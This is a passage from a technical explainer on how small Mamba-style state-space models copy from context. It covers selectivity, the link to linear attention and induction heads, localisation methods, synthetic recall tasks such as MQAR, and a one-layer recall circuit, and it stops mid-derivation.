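# Associative-recall tasks as tests of how small state-space models copy from context

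## What is a state-space model, and what does it mean to locate copying inside one?

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory called the state. At each token, the model shrinks the old state a little, adds something computed from the new token, and computes an output from the result. The equations come from control theory, where engineers use them to describe systems with inputs, outputs and hidden internal variables. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the version best known for language.

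The usual alternative is the Transformer, the architecture of most large language models. A Transformer stores an entry for every token it has read and searches all the entries at each step, so its memory grows with the text. An SSM's memory stays the same size, so it takes less compute to run on long inputs. But it has to fit everything it may need later into that fixed number of values, and it can't recover information it has dropped.

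This makes copying from context difficult. Gu and Dao give the example of a text that contains "Harry Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the model should predict "Potter". It could complete a famous name from its training, but to complete an invented one it must store the pair when it first appears and retrieve the second half when the first half recurs. Researchers isolate this ability by training small SSMs from scratch on artificial sequences whose answers the model can get only by copying. They then analyze the trained models to find the component that does the copying.

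### The recurrence

Take a single channel, meaning one number $x_t$ for each token $t$. The model keeps $N$ numbers for that channel, the vector $h_t$, and updates them at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ sets how the new input spreads over the $N$ slots, and $C_t$ sets how the slots combine into the output $y_t$. In the models discussed here, $A_t$ is diagonal, so each slot has its own decay factor and the slots do not mix. A layer has many channels, each with its own $N$ slots, which makes the full state a matrix of size channels times $N$. The Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters has 5,120 channels and $N = 16$, so its state holds 81,920 numbers per layer, however long the text is.

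Writing the recurrence out in full gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t^\top \,(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1})\, B_s\, x_s$$

so the output is a weighted sum of every input so far. Whether the model can copy by content depends on what sets those weights.

In the older SSMs, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every token. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents the simplest case, a diagonal model called S4D. Its weight on the token $\ell$ steps back is $\sum_n C_n A_n^\ell B_n$, which depends only on $\ell$, so running the model amounts to sliding one long fixed filter along the sequence. Such a layer can output "the token from ten steps ago", but it cannot by itself output "the token that came after the last Harry", because that token's distance changes from text to text and the filter's weights do not depend on the tokens.

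Mamba makes the settings depend on the current token, a property that Gu and Dao call selectivity. The model computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the input, and then uses

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \text{with } \Delta_t B_t \text{ in place of } B_t$$

Here $A$ is a learned negative constant, which keeps every decay factor between 0 and 1. (The formula for the write term in the Mamba paper is slightly more complicated. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code uses the simpler one above.)

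The step size does two jobs at once. A large $\Delta_t$ wipes the state and writes the current token strongly, while a $\Delta_t$ near zero keeps the state and all but ignores the token. Some numbers give a feel for the range. A slot with $A = -1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$ at every token keeps 37% of a stored value after ten tokens. With $\Delta = 0.001$ it takes a thousand tokens to fall that far. Gu and Dao draw the starting values of $\Delta$ from between these two figures, and they start the slots of each channel at $A = -1, -2, -3$ and so on, so an untrained Mamba already has slots with very different lifetimes. In the smallest case, with $N = 1$, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, their published formula reduces to

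$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1, which is the gate of older recurrent networks. The coupling between forgetting and writing is loose in the full model, since $B_t$ can scale a write up or down without touching the decay.

### One token's path through a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks. Each block takes a vector of width $D$ for every token and adds its own output to that vector. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the follow-up by the same two authors, write the steps out in order:

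1. Two linear projections turn the vector into two longer ones, $x$ and $z$, usually with $2D$ channels each. The $x$ branch goes towards the state. The $z$ branch goes straight to the last step.
2. The short convolution replaces each channel of $x$ with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three before it. Every channel has its own four weights, and the channels do not mix. A smooth nonlinearity follows.
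3. Further projections of the convolved $x$ produce $\Delta_t$, with one value per channel, and $B_t$ and $C_t$, with $N$ values each, which all channels share.
4. The state update shrinks each slot by its decay factor and adds the new write.
5. The readout takes the dot product of each channel's $N$ slots with $C_t$.
6. The output gate multiplies the readout, channel by channel, by a nonlinear function of $z$, and a final projection brings the result back to width $D$.

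Of these steps, only the convolution and the recurrence move information from one token position to another. The convolution reaches three tokens back, and the recurrence reaches back as far as the decay allows. The other steps work on one position at a time. Gu and Dao do not count the output gate as a form of selection because it can suppress or pass the recurrence's output but cannot move information between positions.

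The convolution amounts to a second, much smaller memory beside the state. Its reach adds up over layers, and *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) puts it at no more than 192 tokens in a 48-layer model. In a toy model of one or two layers it covers only a handful of tokens, so anything further away has to pass through the state. Most of the disagreement in this field is about the convolution, although it holds few of a block's weights. With $D = 64$, a typical toy width, it has 512 weights, while the block's three big projections have 24,576.

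The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the model computes $B_t$ and $C_t$ after the convolution, so at each token they can carry information about the previous one.

Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads and gives each head one decay value per token, whereas Mamba has a separate value for every slot of every channel. Mamba-2 also computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ directly from the block's input, alongside $x$, and then passes $x$, $B$ and $C$ through convolutions with separate weights. The original equations show the convolution on $x$ alone, but *MatMamba* (2024) and *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) describe it on all three. In the newest version, Lahoti and colleagues replaced the short convolution with learned offsets to $B$ and $C$ and an update that adds a share of the previous token's write to the current one.

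### The state as a sum of outer products

It is easier to see how such a state could store pairs with the decay switched off. Set every decay factor to 1, absorb $\Delta_t$ into $B_t$, and let $x_t$ now stand for the vector of all channels. The update becomes

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t B_t^\top$$

The term $x_t B_t^\top$ is an outer product, the matrix of every entry of $x_t$ times every entry of $B_t$. The state is the running sum of these matrices, and reading it gives

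$$y_t = h_t C_t = \sum_{s \le t} x_s \,(B_s \cdot C_t)$$

Each past token returns its $x_s$, weighted by how well its $B_s$ matches the current $C_t$.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) had arrived at the same object by modifying the Transformer in *Transformers are RNNs*. In attention, the core operation of a Transformer, each token has a query vector, and each earlier token has a key vector and a value vector. The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Standard attention applies an exponential to the match scores, so the model has to keep all the keys and values. Their linear attention instead uses a plain dot product of transformed queries and keys. The multiplications can then be done in a different order, so the model can keep a running sum of key-value outer products and discard the individual tokens. In Mamba's notation, $C$ is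 the query, $B$ is the key and $x$ is the value.

The match is exact except that the 2020 model also divides by a running total of the keys and Mamba does not. Dao and Gu prove that an SSM with one decay value per token becomes causal linear attention without the division when that value is always 1. When the decay values are below 1, each old term loses weight according to the values for all later tokens. This decay is the same across a whole head in Mamba-2 but differs from slot to slot in Mamba.

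In one channel with $N = 2$, storing the value 5 under the key vector (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 7). Reading it with $C$ = (1, 0) returns 5. If the second key vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, it would overlap with the first, the state would be (9.2, 5.6), and the same query would return 9.2. The extra 4.2 is interference, which is error in reading one pair caused by another pair in the same state. With $N = 2$, at most two key vectors can be free of overlap, so a third pair is certain to cause interference.

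The write at token $t$ joins $x_t$ to $B_t$, and the block computes both at the same position. "Harry" and "Potter" sit at different positions. If each token contributed only its own identity, the state would store "Harry" under "Harry" and "Potter" under "Potter", and the model couldn't use this to predict one from the other. Something has to bring information from both tokens to one position before the write. This step is called binding, and most work on copying in SSMs is about where it happens.

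### How Transformers do it

Transformers face the same difficulty. Researchers worked out how transformers solve it first, and now compare SSMs against that solution. Suppose the text contains A B and later A again, and the model should predict B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads in successive layers do this together. (A head is one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel.) At each token, the first head copies information from the previous token, so the position of B also records that A came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses the later A to find that position and raises the probability of B as the next token.

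One layer of attention is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A have no information in common at the start. They cannot be matched until the first head has copied information about A to B's position. The two heads also develop together. In the small Transformers of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second when the model's error dropped, around training step 200.

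The two-head account comes from small attention-only models. In larger models, the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complex, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The two-head account still gives us two steps to look for in an SSM, one that binds and one that matches and copies. Mamba's recurrence is an obvious candidate for the matching and copying step. The binding step could happen in at least two places, the short convolution inside the same block or an earlier block, and we can't determine which from task accuracy.

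### Three tools for localisation

Locating copying in a model means identifying which component, at which token position, carries the information that the answer depends on. Researchers have three main methods for doing this, and much of the disagreement about Mamba comes from treating the results of different methods as interchangeable.

The bluntest method is ablation, which means removing a component from a trained model, typically by setting its output to zero, and measuring how far accuracy falls. A large fall shows that this particular model relies on the component, but not what information the component carries, because the later layers are now getting input unlike anything in their training and may fail for that reason alone.

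A small fall in performance is even harder to interpret, since other parts may be doing the same job. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary Transformers had 13 to 15 heads that scored as induction heads on repeated random sequences of length 128. Removing one of them could easily leave performance intact even if that head had been copying. Sometimes a different mechanism takes over and changes the behaviour. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy token by token. The models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word, because a second set of heads, which copies whole words by meaning, was still running.

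The other kind of ablation trains a fresh model without the component. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba models with the short convolution reduced from four tokens to three, two and one, and then with it removed. Retraining tests whether the architecture can learn the task some other way. If the new model fails, there may be no other way, or the training recipe may not have found one. Success reveals very little about the original model, which may still depend on the component completely.

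Interchange interventions are more precise. Suppose a model reads the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 and then the query C, so the right answer is 3. An experimenter runs the model and saves its internal activations, then replaces the first C with another letter and runs the model again. Nothing in the input now connects C with 3, so the probability of 3 drops sharply. The experimenter then repeats this second run, but overwrites one activation with its saved value from the first run and lets the change flow through the rest of the network. If the probability of 3 recovers, that activation carried the missing information.

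Arora and colleagues overwrote the input to the second block at one token position at a time. Recovery at the value token, 3, means that the first block had already bound C to it and the second block does the retrieval, which they interpret as induction. Recovery at the query means that the first block had already completed the recall, which they call direct retrieval. Recovery at the key, the first C, means that the second block performs the recall.

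Their Transformer is a useful check on the method because the answer is already known for it. With 32 pairs in the sequence and a model width of 256, it gave the right answer a probability of 100%, which fell to 4.8% after the corruption. Restoring the value token brought the probability back to 100%. Restoring the key left it at 5.3% and restoring the query left it at 4.3%, not far above the 3.1% for a random guess among 32 values. These results are what we would expect from an induction circuit.

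An interchange intervention on the second block's input cannot separate the first block's convolution from its recurrence, because that input contains everything the first block did at that position. Separating them requires an intervention inside the first block. The method can also miss information that the model stores in two places, since restoring one copy may not be enough while the other is still corrupt. It can locate information, but it doesn't explain how the component computes it.

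One can try to read the state or the weights directly. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, using a simplified Mamba with no decay, output gate or nonlinearities. The raw state showed no clear pattern because the model stores its tokens in compressed form. They multiplied the state on one side by the weights that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the weights that turn outputs into vocabulary scores. This produced a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, and its large entries corresponded approximately to the pairs in the context.

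Individual weights are much less informative. Rotating the token embeddings by any amount and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes every number in both matrices but leaves the model's behaviour the same. Koren and colleagues therefore argue that evidence for a circuit has to come from quantities that such rotations don't change, such as the product of the two matrices. In a full Mamba block, nonlinearities interrupt these products, so the decoding is less clean. Even a fully readable table proves only that the pairs are in the state. Proving that the model uses them requires changing the table and seeing the answer change with it.

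## What do the synthetic tasks ask, and how do they differ?

Research in this field relies mostly on five artificial tasks. They differ in how much the model has to remember, how long it has to remember it, and whether it has to look anything up by content. Two require no lookup, and in another the model looks for the same token every time.

An example sequence for the recall tasks is A 6 B 3 C 7. It contains three pairs, and in each pair the letter is the key and the digit after it is the value. If the queries are B, C and A, the correct answers are 3, 7 and 6.

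### Plain copying

In the copying task, the model reads a string and then has to repeat it. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) describes a version in which a delimiter marks the end of the string and the model reproduces everything before it. For example, given A 6 B 3 C 7 and the delimiter, the model should output A 6 B 3 C 7.

To copy a random string, a model must store every token, because none can be predicted from the others. There are $V^L$ possible strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and the model needs a different state for each, which takes $L \log_2 V$ bits. A fixed-size memory is therefore too small for strings beyond some length. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* uses this argument to prove that any language model with fixed-size memory fails to copy long random strings. It also proves that a small Transformer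 can copy extremely long ones.

A model can copy short strings of constant length by repeating each token after a fixed delay, whatever the token is. With six tokens and a delimiter, the model outputs the first token at position 7, the second at position 8 and so on, each six steps after it went in. A fixed filter with a weight of 1 at six steps back and 0 everywhere else does this perfectly for any letters and digits, and even the non-selective S4D can learn such a filter. If the length of the string varies, the delay varies with it and a single filter no longer works.

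### Selective copying

Gu and Dao used a version that breaks the fixed delay on purpose. They scatter the tokens to be copied among blanks, at random distances, and the model must return them in order without the blanks. Writing a blank as a dot, these two inputs have the same target, A 6 B 3:

- A · · 6 · B · 3
- · A 6 · · · B 3

If the answer starts at position 9, the four tokens have to move 8, 6, 5 and 4 steps in the first input and 7, 7, 4 and 4 steps in the second. At position 9, a filter that copies from 8 steps back outputs A for the first input and a blank for the second. No other fixed set of weights works for both inputs, let alone for every other arrangement.

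A selective model can set the step size $\Delta_t$ close to zero at each blank. The state then updates as though A, 6, B and 3 were adjacent, which reduces the task to plain copying with regular spacing. In Gu and Dao's comparison on this task, selectivity affected the score far more than the output gate did.

The sequences were 4,096 tokens long, with 16 tokens to remember and a vocabulary of 16 that included the blank. The model had to hold about 63 bits of information for up to a few thousand steps. It never had to use one token to look up another. It could output the stored tokens in order, so a perfect score is evidence that the model can ignore filler, but little evidence about whether it can answer a query.

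### The induction-heads task

In this task, a trigger token appears once within a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. If the trigger is an asterisk, the target for D 4 * 6 B 3 C 7 * is 6. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this task and a single-query recall test to study H3, an SSM from just before Mamba. Gu and Dao then adopted the trigger task as the second of their two synthetic tasks.

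The task is named after the induction heads of Transformers, but it is narrower than what those heads do. An induction head has to handle any repeated token. Here the trigger is the same in every sequence, so the model can encode one rule in its weights, "store the token after the asterisk and ignore the rest". The model still has to identify the previous token, which it can do with the short convolution, but it does not have to compare a query with several stored keys.

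Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and then tested them at lengths up to 1,048,576. Mamba's accuracy stayed perfect even on the longest sequences, about 4,000 times the training length. None of the other models they compared, including Transformers with several kinds of position encoding, stayed accurate beyond about twice the training length.

This result is impressive for how long the model retains information, but the model only has to preserve 4 bits (one token out of 16), whether the gap is ten tokens or a million. For a slot to keep 37% of its content over a million tokens, $\Delta_t |A|$ has to average one millionth per token. The average is far larger in an untrained Mamba, but the model can learn to output a very small $\Delta_t$ on every token except the one it has to recall, and a larger state would not help it do so.

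Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, noted in an online forum summary of the Mamba paper that the model generalises to much longer sequences on "a toy induction task". Another commenter objected that the graph of this result is misleading, because Mamba still can't copy an arbitrary amount of text. If a long enough run of random tokens is repeated, the commenter argued, Mamba's state fills up and it has to make mistakes on the second pass, whereas a Transformer's memory grows with the run. The commenter granted that Mamba can copy some fixed number of tokens when it is predictable that it will need them.

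The objection seems right, and it doesn't contradict the graph, because Gu and Dao lengthened the gap while keeping the number of tokens to remember at one, and the commenter's test increases that number. Chan also pointed out that Gu and Dao did not use the repeated-random-token test from the original work on induction heads, which is close to what the commenter had in mind. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a clear version in which the model reads $s$ random tokens, then the first $s-1$ of them again, and must predict the last one. The model has to keep all the tokens because any of them could be needed. Models whose training suppressed inductive copying scored 66% lower on this test than an ordinary model, so the test does seem to measure that ability.

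### Associative recall with one query

Associative recall (AR) gives the model a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model must output that key's value. For example, if the input is A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the target is 3. The model must bind each value to its key, since 3 is correct only because it came after B, and it must select one pair out of several by content.

The test is much older than SSMs. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to the associative memories of the 1960s and 1980s, and the machine-learning task to two later groups. (This Arora is not the first author of the interchange experiments described earlier.) Graves and colleagues used a recall test in 2014 for networks that could read and write an external memory. Ba and colleagues used one in 2016 for "fast weights", a matrix that a network updates by adding outer products as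 it reads its input. That matrix is nearly the same object as the state of an SSM, so it is not surprising that the test was used again for SSMs. Okpekpe and Orvieto instead credit the task to the 2022 work on induction heads in Transformers, which may well have made the test popular again but is too recent to be the origin of recall tests.

The query comes after the table, so the model has to store all $K$ pairs to answer every possible query correctly. If it stores only some of them, its average accuracy over many sequences will be roughly the share it stored, plus lucky guesses. A perfect score on single-query recall therefore means that the model has stored the whole table, but in the older tests the table was usually small and simple.

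### Associative recall with many queries

By 2023, several models with fixed filters, including H3 and the similar Hyena, could solve single-query AR perfectly at most sequence lengths. But when Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained such models on text, the models recalled earlier word pairs worse than Transformers did. Single-query AR couldn't explain this difference, so the researchers designed a harder task, multi-query associative recall (MQAR).

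In the running example, the model reads A 6 B 3 C 7 and then B, C and A, and must answer 3, 7 and 6, each at the position of its query. Under the more general formal definition, whenever the current token has appeared before, the model should output the token that followed it. Ordinary text requires similar recall. When a phrase repeats, the model must perform a new recall at nearly every word, and the distance back to the first occurrence depends on the text.

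A model whose filters do not depend on the input has trouble when the distance between a token's first occurrence and its repeat varies. If the three queries directly follow the table, B appears 4 positions after its first occurrence, C 3 positions after and A 8 positions after. These distances differ in other sequences. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues argue that such a model has to provide for all the possible distances in advance, and that in practice these models learn approximate solutions that cover only some of them.

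The tests used two-layer models with a vocabulary of 8,192 and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with a width of $D = 64$. The fixed-filter models stayed below 90% accuracy unless $D$ was at least as large as the sequence length. When the fixed filter was replaced with one computed from the input, with a spike at whatever distance separated two matching tokens, the width needed hardly grew with sequence length.

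These experiments did not include Mamba. Its recurrence depends on the input, so the argument about fixed filters does not directly apply to it. If Mamba fails at MQAR, it may be for a different reason.

The older tests had one query in a fixed position and usually fewer than 50 tokens in the vocabulary, while MQAR has several queries in varying positions and thousands of tokens. If a model passes an older test and fails MQAR, we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes caused the failure. Extra queries at the end of the sequence do not by themselves require a bigger memory, since the model had to store the whole table even for one query. But the model does have to read its state several times without losing what it hasn't read yet.

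| Task | Example input | Target | Held at once | Held for | What could pass without recall by key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | A 6 B 3 C 7, delimiter | A 6 B 3 C 7 | The whole string | The length of the string | A fixed delay, if the length never changes |
| Selective copying | A · · 6 · B · 3 | A 6 B 3 | All the tokens that are not blanks, in order | Up to the whole sequence | Skipping blanks and replaying the rest in order |
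| Induction heads | D 4 * 6 B 3 C 7 * | 6 | One token | The gap between the two triggers | Storing whatever follows the trigger |
| Single-query AR | A 6 B 3 C 7 B | 3 | $K$ pairs | Until the query at the end | Guessing among the $K$ values |
| MQAR | A 6 B 3 C 7 B C A | 3, 7, 6 | $K$ pairs | Until each pair's query, at varying distances | Guessing among the $K$ values |

### Settings that change what a score means

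MQAR experiments can differ considerably in what they require of a model. Papers describe most of the settings below in a line or two of an appendix, but several directly affect what the short convolution and the state have to do.

The tasks also differ in vocabulary size. With fewer than 50 tokens and a width of 64, a model can make all its token vectors orthogonal. With 8,192 tokens, some vectors must overlap, so a large vocabulary adds interference even if the number of pairs stays the same. The model also has to learn thousands of token vectors, which makes training harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

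The running example uses letters for keys and digits for values, which helps the model because a digit always means "write a pair now" and a letter never does. Okpekpe and Orvieto describe recall with a single shared vocabulary, in which the same token can be a key in one sequence and a value in the next, so the model has to work out each token's role from its position. Shared tokens can also make a query ambiguous. In the table A B B C, the first B is the value of A and the second is the key for C. If the rule is to output the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, the answer to the query B could be B or C.

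Values also normally come directly after their keys, which suits a convolution four tokens wide. If four filler tokens separated each key from its value, the convolution in a single block could no longer cover both, and the model would have to bind them in some other way. We can't infer from good results on adjacent pairs how well it would do this. Associative Treecall is one variant designed to avoid flat lists of pairs, which it does by arranging the pairs according to a small grammar.

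When a table repeats a key, as in B 3 and B 9, the experimenter has to decide which pair counts, because the short definition of MQAR leaves this open. A state that only adds outer products returns a mixture of 3 and 9. The model should forget or overwrite the earlier pair if the later one counts, and skip the second write if the first one counts, even though the two pairs look alike apart from their order.

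The choice of padding also matters, because a model can easily recognise and ignore a dedicated blank token. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) instead puts four key-value pairs at the start, then distractors made of the same sort of tokens as the task, and one query at the end. In a harder version, the distractors are decoy pairs that reuse the real keys with new values. Only the first value counts, so a rule such as "store anything that looks like a key" does not work.

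Small recurrent models that could handle 32 pairs without this filler fell to chance on four pairs with it, even at 64 tokens, the shortest length tested. A two-layer attention model solved the task. The recurrent models had enough capacity, since the same architecture went from 2% to 100% accuracy after Boesch and Wee varied the distance between pairs and query during training. Both this task and the one on which Mamba scored perfectly at a million tokens require a model to hold information across a gap. They differ mostly in how easily the model can tell what to hold on to, and whether its training taught it to do so.

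The training signal depends on which positions count towards the model's error. Single-query AR has one graded answer per sequence and MQAR has several, so a model learns more from the same number of MQAR sequences. Boesch and Wee tested whether extra graded positions also fix the filler problem, using ten training runs per recipe, each from a different random start. Extra graded positions alone produced a working model in one run, varied distances alone in seven, and both together in six. Ten runs per recipe are too few to distinguish the last two results, but varying the distances clearly helped more than grading extra positions.

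### Chance levels and the rebinding control

It is easy to set the chance level too low. Boesch and Wee draw values from 26 tokens, so a blind guess is right 1 time in 26, or 3.8%. A model can do better than that without any binding by naming a random value from the table in front of it. It picks the right pair with probability $1/K$, and otherwise it may still be right if the pair it picked happens to have the same value:

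$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{26}$$

With 32 pairs this comes to 6.8%, the figure that Boesch and Wee report, and with 8 pairs it comes to 16%. An accuracy of 16% would therefore indicate some real recall with 32 pairs but none with 8. A larger vocabulary widens the gap between a blind guess and a guess among the values present. In the running example, with 8,192 possible values, a blind guess almost never succeeds, but a model that guesses among the three values present will be right a third of the time. In the decoy task, with four pairs and 54 possible values, the same strategy scores 26%, against 1.9% for a blind guess.

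A model could score well above these levels without binding if the data contain a regularity that the experimenter has overlooked. For example, B may have appeared with 3 more often than it should have in training, and the model may have learned that pairing. Boesch and Wee check for this with a rebinding control. They shuffle the values so that no key keeps its own, then count how often the trained model still gives the old answer.

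In the running example, the table might become A 3 B 7 C 6. When queried with B, a model that reads the table outputs 7, so its score against the old answer, 3, drops to about the guessing level. A model that has memorised "B goes with 3", or that is biased toward the token 3, still outputs 3 and keeps its score. For their main comparisons, Boesch and Wee ran this check and trained each model ten times.

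The shuffle control does not detect every shortcut. If the queried key were always second in the table, a model could output the second value without using the key. After the shuffle it would answer 7, just as a model that looked up the key would. Only choosing the query at random reveals this shortcut, because a model that relies on it then gets most of the ordinary questions wrong.

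## How can one Mamba layer solve multi-query recall?

A single Mamba layer can solve MQAR in two steps. The short convolution combines each token with the one before it, and the state update then stores the token with the previous token as its key. Koren and colleagues gave explicit weights that do this, proved that they solve the task, and tested whether trained models learn an equivalent solution.

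The proof is for a simplified Mamba layer without biases, normalisation, the residual connection (which adds a block's input to its output), decay, the output gate or the nonlinearities. This leaves a convolution followed by linear attention. $B_t$ and $C_t$ still depend on the current token, so the layer keeps that part of Mamba's selectivity.

### The circuit with one-hot vectors

The simplest version represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of $V$ numbers with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Let $x_t$ stand for the token at position $t$ in this form, and let $D$ and $N$ both equal $V$. The layer then works in five steps:

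1. **Duplicate.** The input projection makes two copies of $x_t$ and stacks them. Each channel has only one convolution filter, so the layer needs a second copy if it is to fetch the previous token and keep the current one too. Mamba's usual widening from $D$ to $2D$ channels provides exactly enough room.
2. **Shift.** In the first copy, the convolution puts a weight of 1 on the previous token and 0 on the current one. In the second copy it does the reverse. The result is the stacked pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$. A filter two tokens wide is enough, and a standard filter of four can set its other two weights to zero.
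3. **Write.** The projection that computes $B_t$ takes the first half of the pair, so $B_t = x_{t-1}$. The state adds the outer product of the whole pair with $x_{t-1}$.
4. **Read.** The projection that computes $C_t$ takes the second half, so $C_t = x_t$. The current token acts as the query.
5. **Decode.** The output projection keeps the second half of the readout and discards the first. The model compares what is left with every token's embedding, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score.

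After step 3, the state is

$$h_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\tau-1} \\ x_\tau \end{pmatrix} x_{\tau-1}^\top$$

Multiplying by $C_t = x_t$ turns each $x_{\tau-1}^\top$ into the dot product $\langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$, and keeping the second half leaves

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,\langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$$

The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they represent the same token and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore keeps a token only if the token just before it matches the current one. When the current token is a query $q_t$ whose key has appeared exactly once, the only term left is the key's value.

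In the running example, the layer reads A 6 B 3 C 7 and then the queries B, C and A:

| Position | Current token (written as the value) | Previous token (written as the key) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | nothing |
| 2 | 6 | A | nothing |
| 3 | B | 6 | nothing |
| 4 | 3 | B | nothing |
| 5 | C | 3 | nothing |
| 6 | 7 | C | nothing |
| 7 | B | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | C | B | 7 |
| 9 | A | C | 6 |

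The layer writes at every position because nothing in it marks where a pair begins. While reading the table, it stores the three real pairs and two accidental ones, B under 6 and C under 3. The accidental pairs do no harm here because no query is a digit.

Queries also cause writes. At position 8 the layer stores C under B, so if B were queried again, the readout would contain 3 and C in equal parts. The proof of perfect recall requires each key to have occurred only once before its query. Repeated keys are less of a problem in ordinary text, where the word after the second "Harry" is usually "Potter" again, so the extra write reinforces the first one.

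In a Mamba block, the convolution acts as the previous-token head of a Transformer's induction circuit, and the recurrence acts as the induction head. A Transformer needs two layers for these steps, while Mamba does both in one block. If this block were the first of two, an interchange intervention between them would show the answer already complete at the query token. That result counts as direct retrieval, even though the steps inside the block are those of induction.

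In a real architecture, the residual connection would add the query token to the output with a score of 1, which ties it with the right answer. Koren and colleagues cancel this by also writing the negative of each token under that token's own key vector, so that the query retrieves minus itself. Mamba-2's separate convolutions make the duplication in step 1 unnecessary, since the one for $B$ can fetch the previous token while those for $x$ and $C$ pass the current one through.

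### Keys that overlap

One-hot vectors make the circuit exact but far too big. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the state would need $2 \times 8{,}192 \times 8{,}192$ numbers, about 134 million. A usable model needs token vectors with fewer dimensions, which cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

Suppose the keys have only two dimensions, with A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), while the values stay one-hot. Let the digits have key vectors of zero, so that the accidental writes vanish. After the table, the useful half of the state is

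| Value | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is the key vector of the pair that the value belongs to. To answer the query B, the layer takes the dot product of every row with (0.6, 0.8):

- 6 scores $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$
- 3 scores $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.0$
- 7 scores $0 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$

The right answer, 3, still has the highest score, although 7 is only 0.2 behind. For queries A and C, the correct value scores 1.0 and the others score 0.8 or less. Three keys fit into two slots here because the model only has to rank the right value first, which doesn't require a clean readout.

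With key vectors of equal length, a key matches itself better than it matches any other key. One-hot values also keep the scores of different pairs separate. As long as no two keys shared a value, the right value would therefore score highest in exact arithmetic for any number of keys, though its margin would shrink as the number grew. If A's value were also 7, like C's, then when the model queried B, 7 would score 0.6 from A and 0.8 from C. That total of 1.4 would exceed the score for 3, the correct value.

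Real models compress the values too, and then the scores of all the pairs leak into one another in the same way. In the compressed circuit of Koren and colleagues, an embedding matrix $E$ turns each token into $D$ numbers, and a second matrix $F$ reduces those to $N$ numbers. Values go through the first compression only, while keys and queries go through both:

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} E^\top E x_\tau \,\langle F E x_{\tau-1},\, F E x_t \rangle$$

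This approximates the exact circuit when different tokens have nearly orthogonal vectors after each compression. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that $4 \ln V / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to compress $V$ one-hot vectors so that no two overlap by more than $\varepsilon$. For 8,192 tokens and an overlap of up to 0.5, this is about 144 dimensions. The number only doubles when the vocabulary size is squared, and it quadruples when the permitted overlap is halved.

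Compressing the values and compressing the keys both add noise. Let $\varepsilon_v$ be the overlap between compressed values and $\varepsilon_k$ the overlap between compressed keys. The matching pair returns its value with an error of order $\varepsilon_v + \varepsilon_k$. The key match and the value decoding both suppress every other pair, so each adds a much smaller error, of order $\varepsilon_v \varepsilon_k$. With many pairs, these small errors together outweigh the error from the matching pair. They usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, so for $K$ pairs their total grows like $\sqrt{K}$ and reaches $K$ times the individual error only in the worst case. The recall scaling law in the same paper follows from this calculation.

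### Do trained models learn this circuit?

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Looking for the designed circuit's zeros and ones in a trained model would not work, because rotating the weights can hide them without changing what the model computes. For any rotation $Q$, replacing $E$ with $Q^\top E$ and the input projection $P_{\text{in}}$ with $P_{\text{in}} Q$ leaves the product $P_{\text{in}} E$ unchanged, and a matching change at the output preserves the model's predictions.

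Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied together all the matrices that stand between the tokens and the two operations that matter. Write $\xi_t$ for the stacked pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$. Any linear layer of this type, whatever its weights, computes

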